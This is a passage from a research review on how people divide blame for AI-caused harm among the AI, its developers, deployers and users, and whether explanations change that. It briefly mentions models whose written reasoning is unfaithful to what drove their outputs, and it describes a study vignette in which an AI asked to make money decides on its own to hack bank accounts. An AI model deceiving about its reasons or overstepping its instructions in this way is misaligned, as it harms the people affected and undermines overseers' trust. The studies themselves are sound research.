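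Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to its AI as the AI becomes more sophisticated, but their evidence only partly supports this. Participants judged the company less reckless, and its conduct less wrong, when it used a more capable robot. However, the difference in how much they blamed the company fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

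These results suggest that researchers may unintentionally influence how much people blame an AI when they choose the labels on a mechanistic trace, because those labels describe concepts. People may be more likely to think the credit model knew what it was doing if a node in its graph is labelled "ethnicity" than if the same node is labelled "feature 20,417". However, Kneer and Stuart changed several abilities at once, so their results cannot show whether concepts alone would affect blame.

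Perceived autonomy has a similar effect. Joo cites earlier studies in which people gave more blame, and more credit, to AIs that acted autonomously. If a log showed that a manager had set the cut-off and the model had only applied it, the model would look less autonomous, and attention might shift back to the manager.

### Mechanism and bypassing

Some researchers have since tested the Path Model with explanations of AI decisions, but the closest evidence on the effects of mechanistic explanations themselves comes from studies about human behaviour. In those studies, a mechanistic explanation describes behaviour in terms of physical parts and processes, usually neurons, while a psychological explanation describes it in terms of thoughts, desires and plans.

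Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) asked participants to judge people whose decisions were completely caused by earlier events, through either neural or psychological processes. Participants attributed less free will and moral responsibility to the people in the neural version. Both versions were equally deterministic, so determinism alone cannot explain the difference. FORRT's public replication record, *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, which succeeded.

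The leading explanation is that people take a neural description to mean that the person's thinking made no difference. Philosophers call this "bypassing". Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, use an earlier definition by Murray and Nahmias, in which a person's mental states are bypassed when her actions do not causally depend on her beliefs, desires, deliberations and decisions. A neural description need not imply bypassing, because if a man's deliberation is itself something his neurons do, then a full account of the neurons includes the deliberation.

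Murray and Lombrozo studied real bypassing, using stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks over a table, and another man falls backwards and dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman knocks over the table because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

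The first of their seven experiments, with 480 participants, confirmed that people hold a manipulated agent less responsible. The others varied the details one at a time, including whether the manipulator acted deliberately, foresaw the result, and intended the death. Several of these details mattered, but the agent's perceived responsibility dropped most when the manipulator bypassed the agent's mental states instead of, for example, altering the agent's surroundings.

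These findings support the idea that people care whether a person's own thinking produced the action, but they do not show that a neural description always makes people doubt that it did. Judgments also depend on whether the question is abstract or about a specific case. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* recounts that 72% of people held a specific wrongdoer in a deterministic world fully responsible, but when the question was abstract, a large majority said that no one in such a world could be. Blame for an AI harm is nearly always about a specific case with an identifiable victim, so results from abstract questions may exaggerate how much an explanation would reduce blame.

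### Neuroscience and punishment

In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested whether mechanistic ideas affect punishment. They distinguished retribution, which aims to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, from punishment that aims at good consequences such as deterrence. In a survey of 244 Americans, belief in free will was associated with support for retribution but not with support for punishment aimed at good consequences.

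They then ran an experiment with 46 students. Some read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that rejected free will, and the rest read an unrelated passage. All of them recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten another man to death. In the story, treatment would rehabilitate him and a longer sentence would deter nobody, so any further prison time would serve only as retribution. The students who had read Crick's argument recommended about five years on average, and the others about ten.

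In another experiment, with 88 students, some read popular-science articles on brain activity and conscious intention that never mentioned free will or morality. They recommended shorter sentences and blamed the killer less (5.48 against 6.03 on a seven-point scale) than students who had read about nuclear power and headache remedies. The difference in blame statistically accounted for the difference in sentences. In a fourth study, attending an undergraduate neuroscience course also reduced support for retribution.

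Both experiments had small samples. In the one with 88 students, the articles reduced belief in free will only marginally (p = 0.07), although a separate, larger test found a clear effect. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) also give a reason to doubt the explanation. They found that changing people's general beliefs about free will did not affect their moral judgments, but changing how capable of choosing a particular person seemed affected them a good deal. This fits the Path Model, in which blame depends on facts about the agent and not on views about human nature.

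The students in Shariff and colleagues' experiments learned about brains in general but nothing about the killer's brain. That is like reading an article on how neural networks work, whereas a trace concerns one decision. Evidence about a particular offender's brain is a better comparison, and it gives less reason to expect a large effect.

Blakey and Kremsmayer (2018), in *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?*, asked 759 people to judge a man who had attacked his neighbour with a hammer after being provoked. Defence testimony described him as normally impulsive or normally self-controlled, in either neurobiological or cognitive terms. Participants who read the neurobiological version held him less responsible for his impulsive disposition than those who read the cognitive version, but did not blame him less for the attack. The two groups did not differ on how freely he had chosen,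 how dangerous he was or how much punishment he deserved. If anything, the neurobiological group was more inclined to think that he had acted consciously and "really wanted" to do it.

The man's usual behaviour mattered more. Participants blamed him more if he was normally self-controlled, apparently because they thought he had been free to choose otherwise. The neural testimony explained his temperament but gave them little reason to think he could not have stopped himself that day.

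Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, looked more narrowly at the phrase "my brain made me do it". Participants read about Jim, whose car had struck a man, and learned that an area of Jim's brain associated with aggression was unusually active. In one version, Jim's brain "makes him have aggressive feelings", and in the other he has them. Among 609 people, the first wording slightly lowered ratings of Jim's guilt, from 4.56 to 4.28 on a seven-point scale, but did not change the sentences they recommended. The effect did not appear among 1,794 people who read a different story, about a falling flowerpot, or among 1,810 people in an exact repeat of the original experiment. Further statistical analysis gave strong evidence that the wording has no effect.

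These experiments suggest that wording that separates a person from his brain isn't enough to excuse him. They don't show that neural evidence is irrelevant, because both versions included the same fact about Jim's brain. They are also a reason to be cautious about the small studies in this field, since the first result was statistically significant and came from more than six times as many participants as either of Shariff and colleagues' two experiments.

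Findings in the wider literature are also mixed. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (Allen, Vold and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which trial judges recommended shorter sentences when psychiatric testimony included the biological causes of an illness. In another study, brain images presented by the prosecution increased recommendations of the death penalty. Schweitzer and colleagues combined four of their own experiments in a meta-analysis and found no effect on guilty verdicts, but that analysis covers only one group's studies and one outcome, so it doesn't establish whether neural evidence affects blame more generally. Neural explanations seem to reduce blame in some cases, most plausibly when they convince people that a particular person lacked control.

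### Less blame, longer confinement

Opposing effects may explain some of the null results. Legal scholars call biological evidence a double-edged sword because it may make a defendant seem both less responsible and more dangerous. Berryessa found that potential jurors who learned of a defendant's biological risk factors thought him less responsible and more likely to commit further crimes.

According to Blakey and Kremsmayer, Cheung and Heine found something similar with a genetic explanation of violence. The explanation made the offender seem less in conscious control, which predicted a shorter sentence, and more likely to reoffend, which predicted a longer one. In Cheung and Heine's first two studies, the average sentence hardly changed, so looking only at sentences would have suggested that the explanation had no effect. Opposing effects like these cannot account for Blakey and Kremsmayer's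 own result, however, because they measured blame and dangerousness separately and neither changed.

Allen and colleagues tried to separate the motives by having people recommend two kinds of confinement. They asked 330 Americans to imagine judging a man guilty of sexual assault. Some participants learned that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses. Others learned that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and a third group learned that he was healthy. In the tumour and disorder cases, treatment had either succeeded or failed. Participants recommended up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of involuntary hospitalisation.

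| Average recommendation or rating | Tumour | Psychological disorder | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison (years) | 0.95 | 1.65 | 2.49 |
| Involuntary hospitalisation (years) | 1.99 | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| Blameworthiness, treatment succeeded (1 to 7) | 5.23 | 5.98 | – |
| Blameworthiness, treatment failed (1 to 7) | 5.44 | 6.06 | – |
| Danger to society, treatment succeeded (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 5.09 | – |
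| Danger to society, treatment failed (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 6.13 | – |

The tumour reduced blame and prison time and increased time in hospital, although the effect on hospitalisation was small and only just statistically significant. When treatment had failed, participants considered the man with the tumour about as dangerous as the man with the psychological disorder, and when it had succeeded they considered him less dangerous, so greater fear of him does not explain the longer time in hospital. Allen and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt a greater obligation to provide medical care, or may have wanted to keep him at a distance, but they did not test either explanation.

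The comparison also changed more than the description. Most people would not regard a tumour as part of the man's character, and participants did see his crime as less of an expression of who he was. Ordinary brain activity might not have had the same effect. The man in Blakey and Kremsmayer's study had no tumour, only a brain that made him impulsive, and people blamed him as much as they did when the testimony never mentioned his brain.

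### From brains to AI models

People usually explain each other's behaviour by referring to thoughts and desires, so a neural explanation can tell them something new. With an AI, most people already assume that there is only machinery inside. Telling them that a computation produced the low score adds little, and since Joo's participants assigned the AI only about 8% of the responsibility, there was little blame to reduce. The excusing effect of neuroscience, which is not very reliable even for humans, probably has no close equivalent for the AI itself. A trace could even increase the AI's blame, because someone who thought of the credit model as a calculator might be surprised to learn that it contains something like a concept of ethnicity.

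Bypassing may have a closer counterpart in language models. If a mechanistic trace shows that a model's written reasoning was unfaithful, the stated reasons may have made no difference to the outcome, which is roughly what bypassing means. People might conclude that the AI was never really reasoning and focus on the humans who deployed it. They might also conclude that it lied. That reaction is plausible too, given an earlier study cited by Kneer and Stuart in which people were as willing to attribute an intention to deceive to an AI as to a human.

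Unlike a brain tumour, an AI also has makers. Murray and Lombrozo describe a study by Feltz in which people excused a man significantly more when another agent had manipulated him than when a tumour had influenced him. They also cite a study by Phillips and Shaw in which people blamed workers less for attacking a village when their government had deliberately manipulated them into it than when it had influenced them unintentionally. By analogy, evidence that a developer had deliberately trained a model to reject people from certain districts might reduce blame of the AI more than evidence that the model had learned to do so by accident.

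Allen and colleagues found that whether the treatment had worked made a large difference to how dangerous the man seemed but very little to how blameworthy he seemed. A trace that lets engineers find and fix a fault in one component may similarly reassure people about how the model will behave in future without changing their view of who was to blame for the harm it has already done. If engineers cannot find or fix the fault, people may want the bank to withdraw the model even if they blame nobody.

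The Path Model applies most directly to the loan officer, the bank's managers and the engineers because they are human, so its predictions about them don't depend on an analogy with brains. A trace of the AI is evidence about these people's circumstances rather than an account of their minds.

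## Experiments that show people an AI's explanation after harm

A few researchers have varied whether a machine gives an explanation and then asked people whom they blame when something goes wrong. The explanations in these experiments are far simpler than the traces engineers can now produce. Most are a sentence of text or a photograph with some regions highlighted, and none traces a model's computation from input to output.

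### Robots that explain their mistakes

*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) is an early study of how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect how people assign blame. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), the study found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake.

Baum and colleagues' argument about Herbert, the personnel manager, suggests the opposite, since they think an explanation takes away the user's excuse. Timing may explain the difference. Herbert reads the explanation before he decides and can act on it. An explanation given after a mistake can only show what went wrong, and may clear someone whom others would otherwise suspect of mishandling the robot. Arntz, Eimler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Influence of Autonomy and Transparency on Blame and Credit*, studied the same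 two factors again in a short paper on flawed collaboration between people and robots.

A robot's mistake rarely has an offensive reason behind it, but an AI's reason for rejecting a job applicant may be worse than the rejection itself.

### A rejected applicant and a dying patient

Lima and colleagues examined such reasons in three experiments with a total of 1,153 people in the United States. Each participant read one version of a short story in which an AI makes a decision about someone called Taylor, then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved, from 0 (none at all) to 6 (extreme). The "user" is a company in one story and a hospital in the others, so it corresponds to the deployer. None of the stories includes an individual operator like the loan officer.

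In the first experiment, 209 people read about Taylor, a recent graduate who applies to a technology firm for a job as a junior software developer. The firm's AI rejects her. Participants read a rejection email that gave no reason, one that said she lacked the necessary experience, or one that said she was rejected because she was a woman.

The second experiment, with 406 people, concerns a hospital that uses an AI to assess emergency patients. Taylor arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, common symptoms of a heart attack, and the AI classes her as non-critical. It gives no reason, a neutral reason (she has no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory one (she is a woman). After she waits eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies.

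The third experiment, with 538 people, varies the hospital story. Taylor is either a woman or an African American person, and has symptoms of either a heart attack or kidney failure. This makes some of the discriminatory reasons more realistic, because doctors may lawfully consider race in some decisions about kidney disease, whereas an employer is unlikely to admit to rejecting someone for being a woman.

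| Average blame (0 to 6) | No explanation | Neutral explanation | Discriminatory explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, hiring: AI | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| Study 1, hiring: developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| Study 1, hiring: deployer | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| Study 2, hospital: AI | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| Study 2, hospital: developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| Study 2, hospital: deployer | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
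| Study 3, hospital: AI | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| Study 3, hospital: developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| Study 3, hospital: deployer | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |

A neutral explanation did not significantly change how much participants blamed any party in any of the experiments, compared with no explanation. Participants did notice the explanation. In the hiring story, for example, their ratings of how much the AI had explained its decision rose by more than two points.

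A discriminatory explanation raised blame of the developer every time, by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. In the hiring experiment, the version of the email accounted for 17% of the variation in blame of the developer, 8% for the firm and 1% for the AI. The comparable figures in the hospital experiments were 6% and 7% for the developer, and no more than 2% for the hospital or the AI. The hospital figures are partial eta squared, which sets aside variation due to the other factors in the design.

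The evidence for an effect on blame of the deployer is weaker than the evidence for the developer. The effect was large in the hiring story, but in the two hospital stories blame of the deployer rose by only about 0.3 points compared with no explanation, and neither increase was statistically significant. Lima and colleagues found a significant effect on the deployer when they pooled the three experiments, though it was smaller than the effect on the developer.

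People mostly judged the hospital by what happened to Taylor. In the second experiment, her death raised blame of the hospital from 4.40 to 5.16, more than it raised blame of the developer (4.16 to 4.63) or the AI (3.15 to 3.75). Lima and colleagues suggest this is because developers decide what explanations a system gives, while deployers control how it is used and so how much harm it can do. A simpler possibility is that people hold the developer responsible for whatever is wrong inside the model, and the hospital responsible for leaving a sick woman in a waiting room for eight hours.

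Lima and colleagues found no effect from neutral explanations, but they could have missed a small one, particularly if it varied from story to story. They planned for at least 67 people in each group of the first experiment, enough to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation but not a small one. Across all three experiments, about 400 people read a story with no explanation and about 380 read one with a neutral explanation, so a large effect on blame of the developer or deployer would almost certainly have appeared.

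In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues also tried to change how people saw the AI. Some participants read that it had learned from past decisions which patients to prioritise, without explicit rules from its developers. Matthias based the responsibility gap on this feature of learning machines. The added information barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, and had no significant effect on blame. Either one sentence is too little to convey the point, or people don't think that a developer who leaves a machine to find its own rules has given up control of it. In either case, an accurate account of how a model works may have little effect on people's judgments if it doesn't change who they think is in charge.

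### Why the content matters

Every explanation has some content, so no experiment can fully separate the effect of receiving an explanation from the effect of its content. The neutral condition tests the effect of giving people a dull, plausible reason instead of no explanation. Lima and colleagues' results suggest that such a reason changes little, but an outrageous one changes a good deal.

This fits the Path Model, in which blame starts with a violated norm. Unlike a rejection without a reason, "Because you are a woman" makes the violation obvious. The explanation therefore gave participants a reason to blame someone, but little help in deciding whom. In the hiring story, blame of both the developer and the firm rose by more than a point. The email didn't show whether the firm had asked for a system that preferred men, the developer had failed to test for bias, or both.

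The neutral explanation in the hospital stories, that the patient had no pre-existing conditions, is a weak reason to make someone with the symptoms of a heart attack wait eight hours. A cardiologist might find it damning. Participants, however, judged the decision about as fair with the explanation as without it, and did not blame anyone significantly more. An explanation may affect readers' judgment only if it reveals a breach of a rule they already know. Evidence of sexism does this, but evidence of a clinical error may not. A mechanistic trace will usually be closer to evidence of a clinical error, so its effect on blame could depend heavily on an expert explaining what it means.

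The stories also gave participants no reason to doubt that the explanations stated the AI's real reasons. In the tests of written reasoning described earlier, however, models often did not mention what had influenced them. A biased system in real use would therefore tend to produce something like the neutral email, and its readers would see no reason to blame anyone more.

### Blame of the AI

Surprisingly, people did not blame the AI more when it gave an openly sexist or racist explanation than when it gave none. Citing earlier work by Bigman and colleagues, Lima and colleagues suggest that people may think a machine lacks the mental capacities needed for prejudice. If so, people would take a discriminatory explanation as a sign of a fault in the system rather than a bad motive, and would look to the humans for the motive.

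Participants disagreed about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 written justifications by theme. With the other themes and the experimental conditions held constant, people who stressed the machine's part in the decision, or wrote that it was to blame, gave it 1.77 points more blame. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it 1.36 points less, and those who mentioned its programming gave it 1.02 points less. A statistical model that included these themes explained about 44% of the variation in blame of the AI, compared with about 3% without them.

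Those percentages exaggerate how much the themes explain. Someone who writes that "the system is to blame" has largely restated the rating she is supposed to justify, so a strong association is almost guaranteed. Still, how much a person blames an AI seems to depend more on her general view of machines than on whether the AI explains itself.

Blaming the AI didn't reduce blame for the people behind it, either. Participants who stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more, by 0.33 points, and the deployer about the same. They rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. This may be why the AI received about half of the maximum blame here but very little in Joo's study, where participants divided a fixed total among the parties.

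### A poisoned friend

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues had people use an AI app themselves before judging it, instead of reading about Taylor. In the first experiment, 410 participants imagined that they were picking mushrooms for a meal. They looked at 15 photographs and decided which mushrooms to take, with advice from an app called Forestly. About half saw only the app's classification. The rest also saw two visual explanations: a version of the photograph that highlighted the regions most important to the classification, and some similar example images.

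Participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a poisonous mushroom, which made the friend ill. They rated how much blame they and the AI each deserved, from 1 to 7. Those who had seen explanations blamed the AI less than those who had not (3.72 on average, compared with 4.15). The difference was statistically significant but small (d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). They did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53, compared with 5.34).

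One theory that Mara and colleagues considered is that users make the app a scapegoat. If an explanation gives a user the chance to notice a mistake, she can't blame the app so easily and would blame herself more. Participants did blame the AI less, which fits this theory, but they didn't clearly blame themselves more. Participants in the first experiment weren't asked about the developers, so it's unclear whether some of the blame shifted to them. People might also have become more lenient towards an app that seemed to be making an effort.

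The second experiment, with 501 people, showed each type of explanation to a different group. One group saw only the highlighted regions, a form of feature attribution. Another saw similar images. A third saw the output of network dissection, a method that finds the classifier's most important internal detectors, highlights the parts of the photograph where they responded most strongly, and labels what each detector has learned to recognise. A control group saw no explanation.

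| Average blame (1 to 7) | AI | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Highlighted regions | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Similar images | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Labelled internal detectors | 4.60 | 4.74 |

None of the explanations significantly changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves, once the researchers corrected for comparing three groups with the same control. The largest difference was in self-blame among people who saw similar images. It was as big as the effect in the first experiment, and Mara and colleagues think a larger study should follow it up. The difference makes some sense, because users can compare a mushroom with photographs themselves and may later feel they should have spotted the mismatch.

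Of all the explanations in these experiments, the labelled detectors come nearest to a mechanistic trace, because they identify components inside the model. They still fall far short of the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt, because they show what particular detectors responded to but not how the responses combined to produce the verdict "edible". The labels did not make people blame the AI more, although Kneer and Stuart's results on robots with richer concepts suggested they might. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.32 standard deviations to an increase of 0.16, so a large increase is unlikely. But a detector in a mushroom classifier has little moral significance, and a label such as "ethnicity" in a credit model could affect people quite differently.

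That interval and those for the other two methods also include the decrease of 0.25 found in the first experiment. The second experiment had only about 125 people per group, compared with just over 200 in the first, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the earlier effect. Lima and colleagues' data are similarly inconclusive. In their first two experiments, a neutral explanation lowered blame of the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant, and in the third and largest, blame rose very slightly. Explanations may make people a little more forgiving of an AI, but the evidence is weak.

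A more basic problem is that Mara and colleagues' participants never saw an explanation of the mistake that poisoned their friend in the story. They saw explanations of the app's other classifications, and then read that it had been wrong. The experiments therefore measure how previous use of an app that gives explanations affects blame. An investigator would instead want to know what people conclude when they see that the app gave too much weight to the colour of the cap and ignored the gills.

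Participants' comments suggest what they would look for. One who blamed themselves wrote that an expert could have checked the mushroom, and another wrote that developers must check their app. These comments concern capacity and obligation, as the Path Model would predict. People who thought they could have recognised the wrong classification blamed themselves more, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.17). Blaming the AI was unrelated to blaming oneself (r = 0.01). People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (r = 0.63), as one would expect if many people treat the AI and its makers as a single party.

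### Explanations as a shield

A year before publishing their experiments, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that developers could use post-hoc explanations to escape blame. Examples of such explanations are a list of the inputs that counted most and a statement of what the applicant would have to change to get a different result.

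Their argument starts from the philosopher Scanlon's view that we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. An AI that offers reasons may seem to act on them. People may then think that it made its decision intentionally and could have made a better one, and both beliefs tend to increase blame. The AI would take some of the blame that its makers deserve.

Explanations may also make the people a decision affects look responsible for it. Some researchers promote explanations as a way to give people control over automated decisions, by showing them how to contest or change a result. Lima and colleagues reply that this control is often illusory. A person who learns she was refused a loan because she has too little collateral usually can't do much about it. But others may now feel that she knows what the bank wants and that it is her own fault if she is refused again.

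Developers could exploit both effects because they largely decide what an explanation contains. They could word it so that the AI seems to have acted alone, or emphasise what the applicant could have done differently. Lima and colleagues connect this to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel and colleagues for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect action. They add that a deployer, such as a bank, has power over its applicants and can use the same tactics on them. But the bank also depends on the developer, and may take the developer's share of the blame because it is closer to the harm.

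The experiments give little support to the claim that explanations move blame onto the AI. In the 2023 experiments, an AI that explained itself never received significantly more blame than one that did not, and Mara and colleagues' first experiment found a decrease. The hiring email is a good test because it presents the AI as the decision-maker ("Our hiring AI system has decided this"), but the AI received no more blame than when the email gave no reason. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, so making an AI look guilty might not help its developers much.

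The claim about decision subjects remains untested. None of the 2023 experiments measured whether participants blamed Taylor. In Mara and colleagues' study, the victim was a friend who ate the mushroom, not someone who had received an explanation and failed to act on it. A proper test would show participants an applicant who learned what to change, did not change it and was then refused again.

The evidence better supports the idea that developers benefit from choosing what an explanation says. Suppose a hiring system rejects a woman because of her sex. Going by the figures from Lima and colleagues' first experiment, the developer can expect a blame rating of about 5.3 if the explanation gives this reason, and about 3.8 if it mentions only her lack of experience. The corresponding gaps in the hospital experiments were 1.0 and 0.9 points. Developers therefore have a clear motive to leave an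 improper reason out of the explanation, and they could do so without an outright lie, since the applicant may well lack experience too. Sengupta and colleagues' warning about SHAP implies that developers could do the same with numerical explanations.

The misleading explanation, however, protects the developer from blame no better than giving no explanation, which produced a blame rating of about 3.5 in the first experiment. A developer who wants only to avoid blame gains nothing by adding explanations, and risks that one of them will reveal something damaging. The incentive to mislead should be strongest where the developer has to give an explanation, for example because the law or a customer requires one.

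This comparison assumes that nobody finds out the stated reason was false. The participants who read the neutral email had no evidence of discrimination, and Lima and colleagues did not later tell them about it. If people learned that a developer had deliberately left out the real reason, they would probably blame the developer more than if it had been honest, because the concealment would be a separate, intentional wrong. Mechanistic traces might matter most in this situation, because they could expose the false explanation, but the experiments so far do not cover it.

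Lima and colleagues' 2022 paper also recommends that developers first ask whether a system needs explanations, and that they prefer models simple enough for people to understand directly over opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. It advises them to test explanations on the people who will receive them and to avoid wording that presents the AI as an agent. The results so far suggest that this wording is a minor issue, so a regulator with limited time would do better to check whether explanations leave out the factors that drove the decisions.

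### If the AI did take the blame

Even if explanations do not increase blame of the AI, many people blame it anyway, and courts have to decide how to handle that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm, including a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

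At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to reassign that fault, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the transfer is calculated. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this could cost victims money, since many American states reduce or bar compensation when the victim is partly at fault.

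The experiment did not vary explanations, so it can't show that a company would gain by having its AI explain itself. It does show that if another style of explanation, perhaps a fluent first-person account from a language model, made people blame the AI more, the company might pay less and the victim might receive less compensation, even though the AI could never pay anything itself.

### Fewer appeals

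An explanation could also protect the people responsible for a decision by discouraging anyone from challenging it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of an AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some received one of how it had reached its recommendation, and some received none.

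On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

Lima and colleagues found that a neutral explanation had almost no effect on blame, but here either kind of explanation made people noticeably less inclined to appeal. A general description of the AI reduced that inclination nearly as much as an account of the particular recommendation, although only the second could help someone find a mistake in her own case. Much of the effect may therefore come from receiving any explanation, rather than from what it reveals.

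Fewer appeals benefit a court whose decisions are sound, but when a decision is wrong, an appeal may be the only time anyone examines how it was made. The release mentions no comparison between good and bad rulings, so it is unclear whether explanations mainly discourage hopeless appeals or discourage justified ones just as much. The experiment also did not measure blame, but an applicant who accepts a polite explanation of her refused loan will not ask for the file, so the manager who approved the use of postcodes may never have to answer for it.

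Even with an explanation, the average participant still leaned slightly towards appealing. Participants only imagined losing a case, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real court, where litigants have money or liberty at stake, have to pay for an appeal and often have a lawyer to advise them.

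## Operator, developer or AI: who is blamed for a joint decision

Knowing where blame falls without a trace helps show whether a trace moves it. Suppose outsiders learn only that a loan officer and a credit model refused an application together and that the refusal was wrong. They have to divide the responsibility using what they already assume about people and machines. Several experiments measure those assumptions with stories in which nobody inspects the AI's workings.

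### A human paired with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. Some read that the team was two employees, and others that it was an employee and an AI system with the same duties. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake but did not identify which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, where 50 meant an equal split and 100 put all of it on one particular employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

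| The team's mistake | Employee | Share with a human partner | Share with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
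| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The employee's share was between 7 and 13 points higher with an AI partner, and about 10 points higher on average. The seriousness of the mistake made little difference.

People are less willing to blame an AI than a colleague, which explains part of the effect. Participants who imagined working with a colleague gave the colleague more than half of the responsibility. With an AI partner they shifted less of it, although in the first experiment they still gave the AI slightly more than they gave themselves. Those who judged somebody else gave the human about 65% of the responsibility and the AI the rest, a substantial share for a machine. Similarly, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people hold AI assistants partly responsible even when the assistants only advise a human and people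 see them as tools.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the human's extra share of responsibility comes from perceived autonomy. An AI works within limits that other people set, so participants may have assumed that any discretion lay with the employee. In the second experiment, participants judged which team member acted more independently, and their answers statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average effect of 12.2. Participants in the fourth experiment saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but those ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility. The evidence for autonomy is only suggestive, because participants rated it just after responsibility and on the same kind of slider, so one answer may have influenced the other.

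The researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand, but the effect appeared in all four experiments and was weak only in the first (p = 0.036). A bigger problem for the question of who gets the blame is that the slider had only two ends, so participants could not use it to blame the software company or the bank's managers.

People may also react differently when they make a decision themselves. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had participants play a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how to split money with someone who has no say. Participants decided jointly with either another human or a machine, and the type of partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty they felt.

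### Who broke a rule, and who chose to

The lending stories left out what each team member had done. People rely heavily on that information when they have it. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed a human or machine more if it had violated a norm, and the difference was about the same for both. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

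People may still blame a human more than a machine when both are at fault. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a survey of almost 5,000 people about cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. Respondents blamed the human driver more when both made mistakes that led to an accident.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In their stories, a user, Henry Brown, wants money, and a widely used AI gets it by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. In the misuse version, Henry tells the AI to break into the accounts. In the misalignment version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack the accounts on its own. Participants rated each party on a separate scale.

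| Average blame (0 to 100) | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 87 | 47 | – |
| Misalignment | 50 | 74 | – |
| Misuse, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Misalignment, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants put more blame on whichever of the two, the user or the AI, had decided on the crime. However, when a developer had done too little testing, they blamed the developer more than the AI that chose the hacking. In another misalignment story, which had no developer, the AI also chose the goal because it wanted more influence over society, but the ratings hardly changed. Participants apparently cared little about how much else the AI had decided once it had picked the illegal method.

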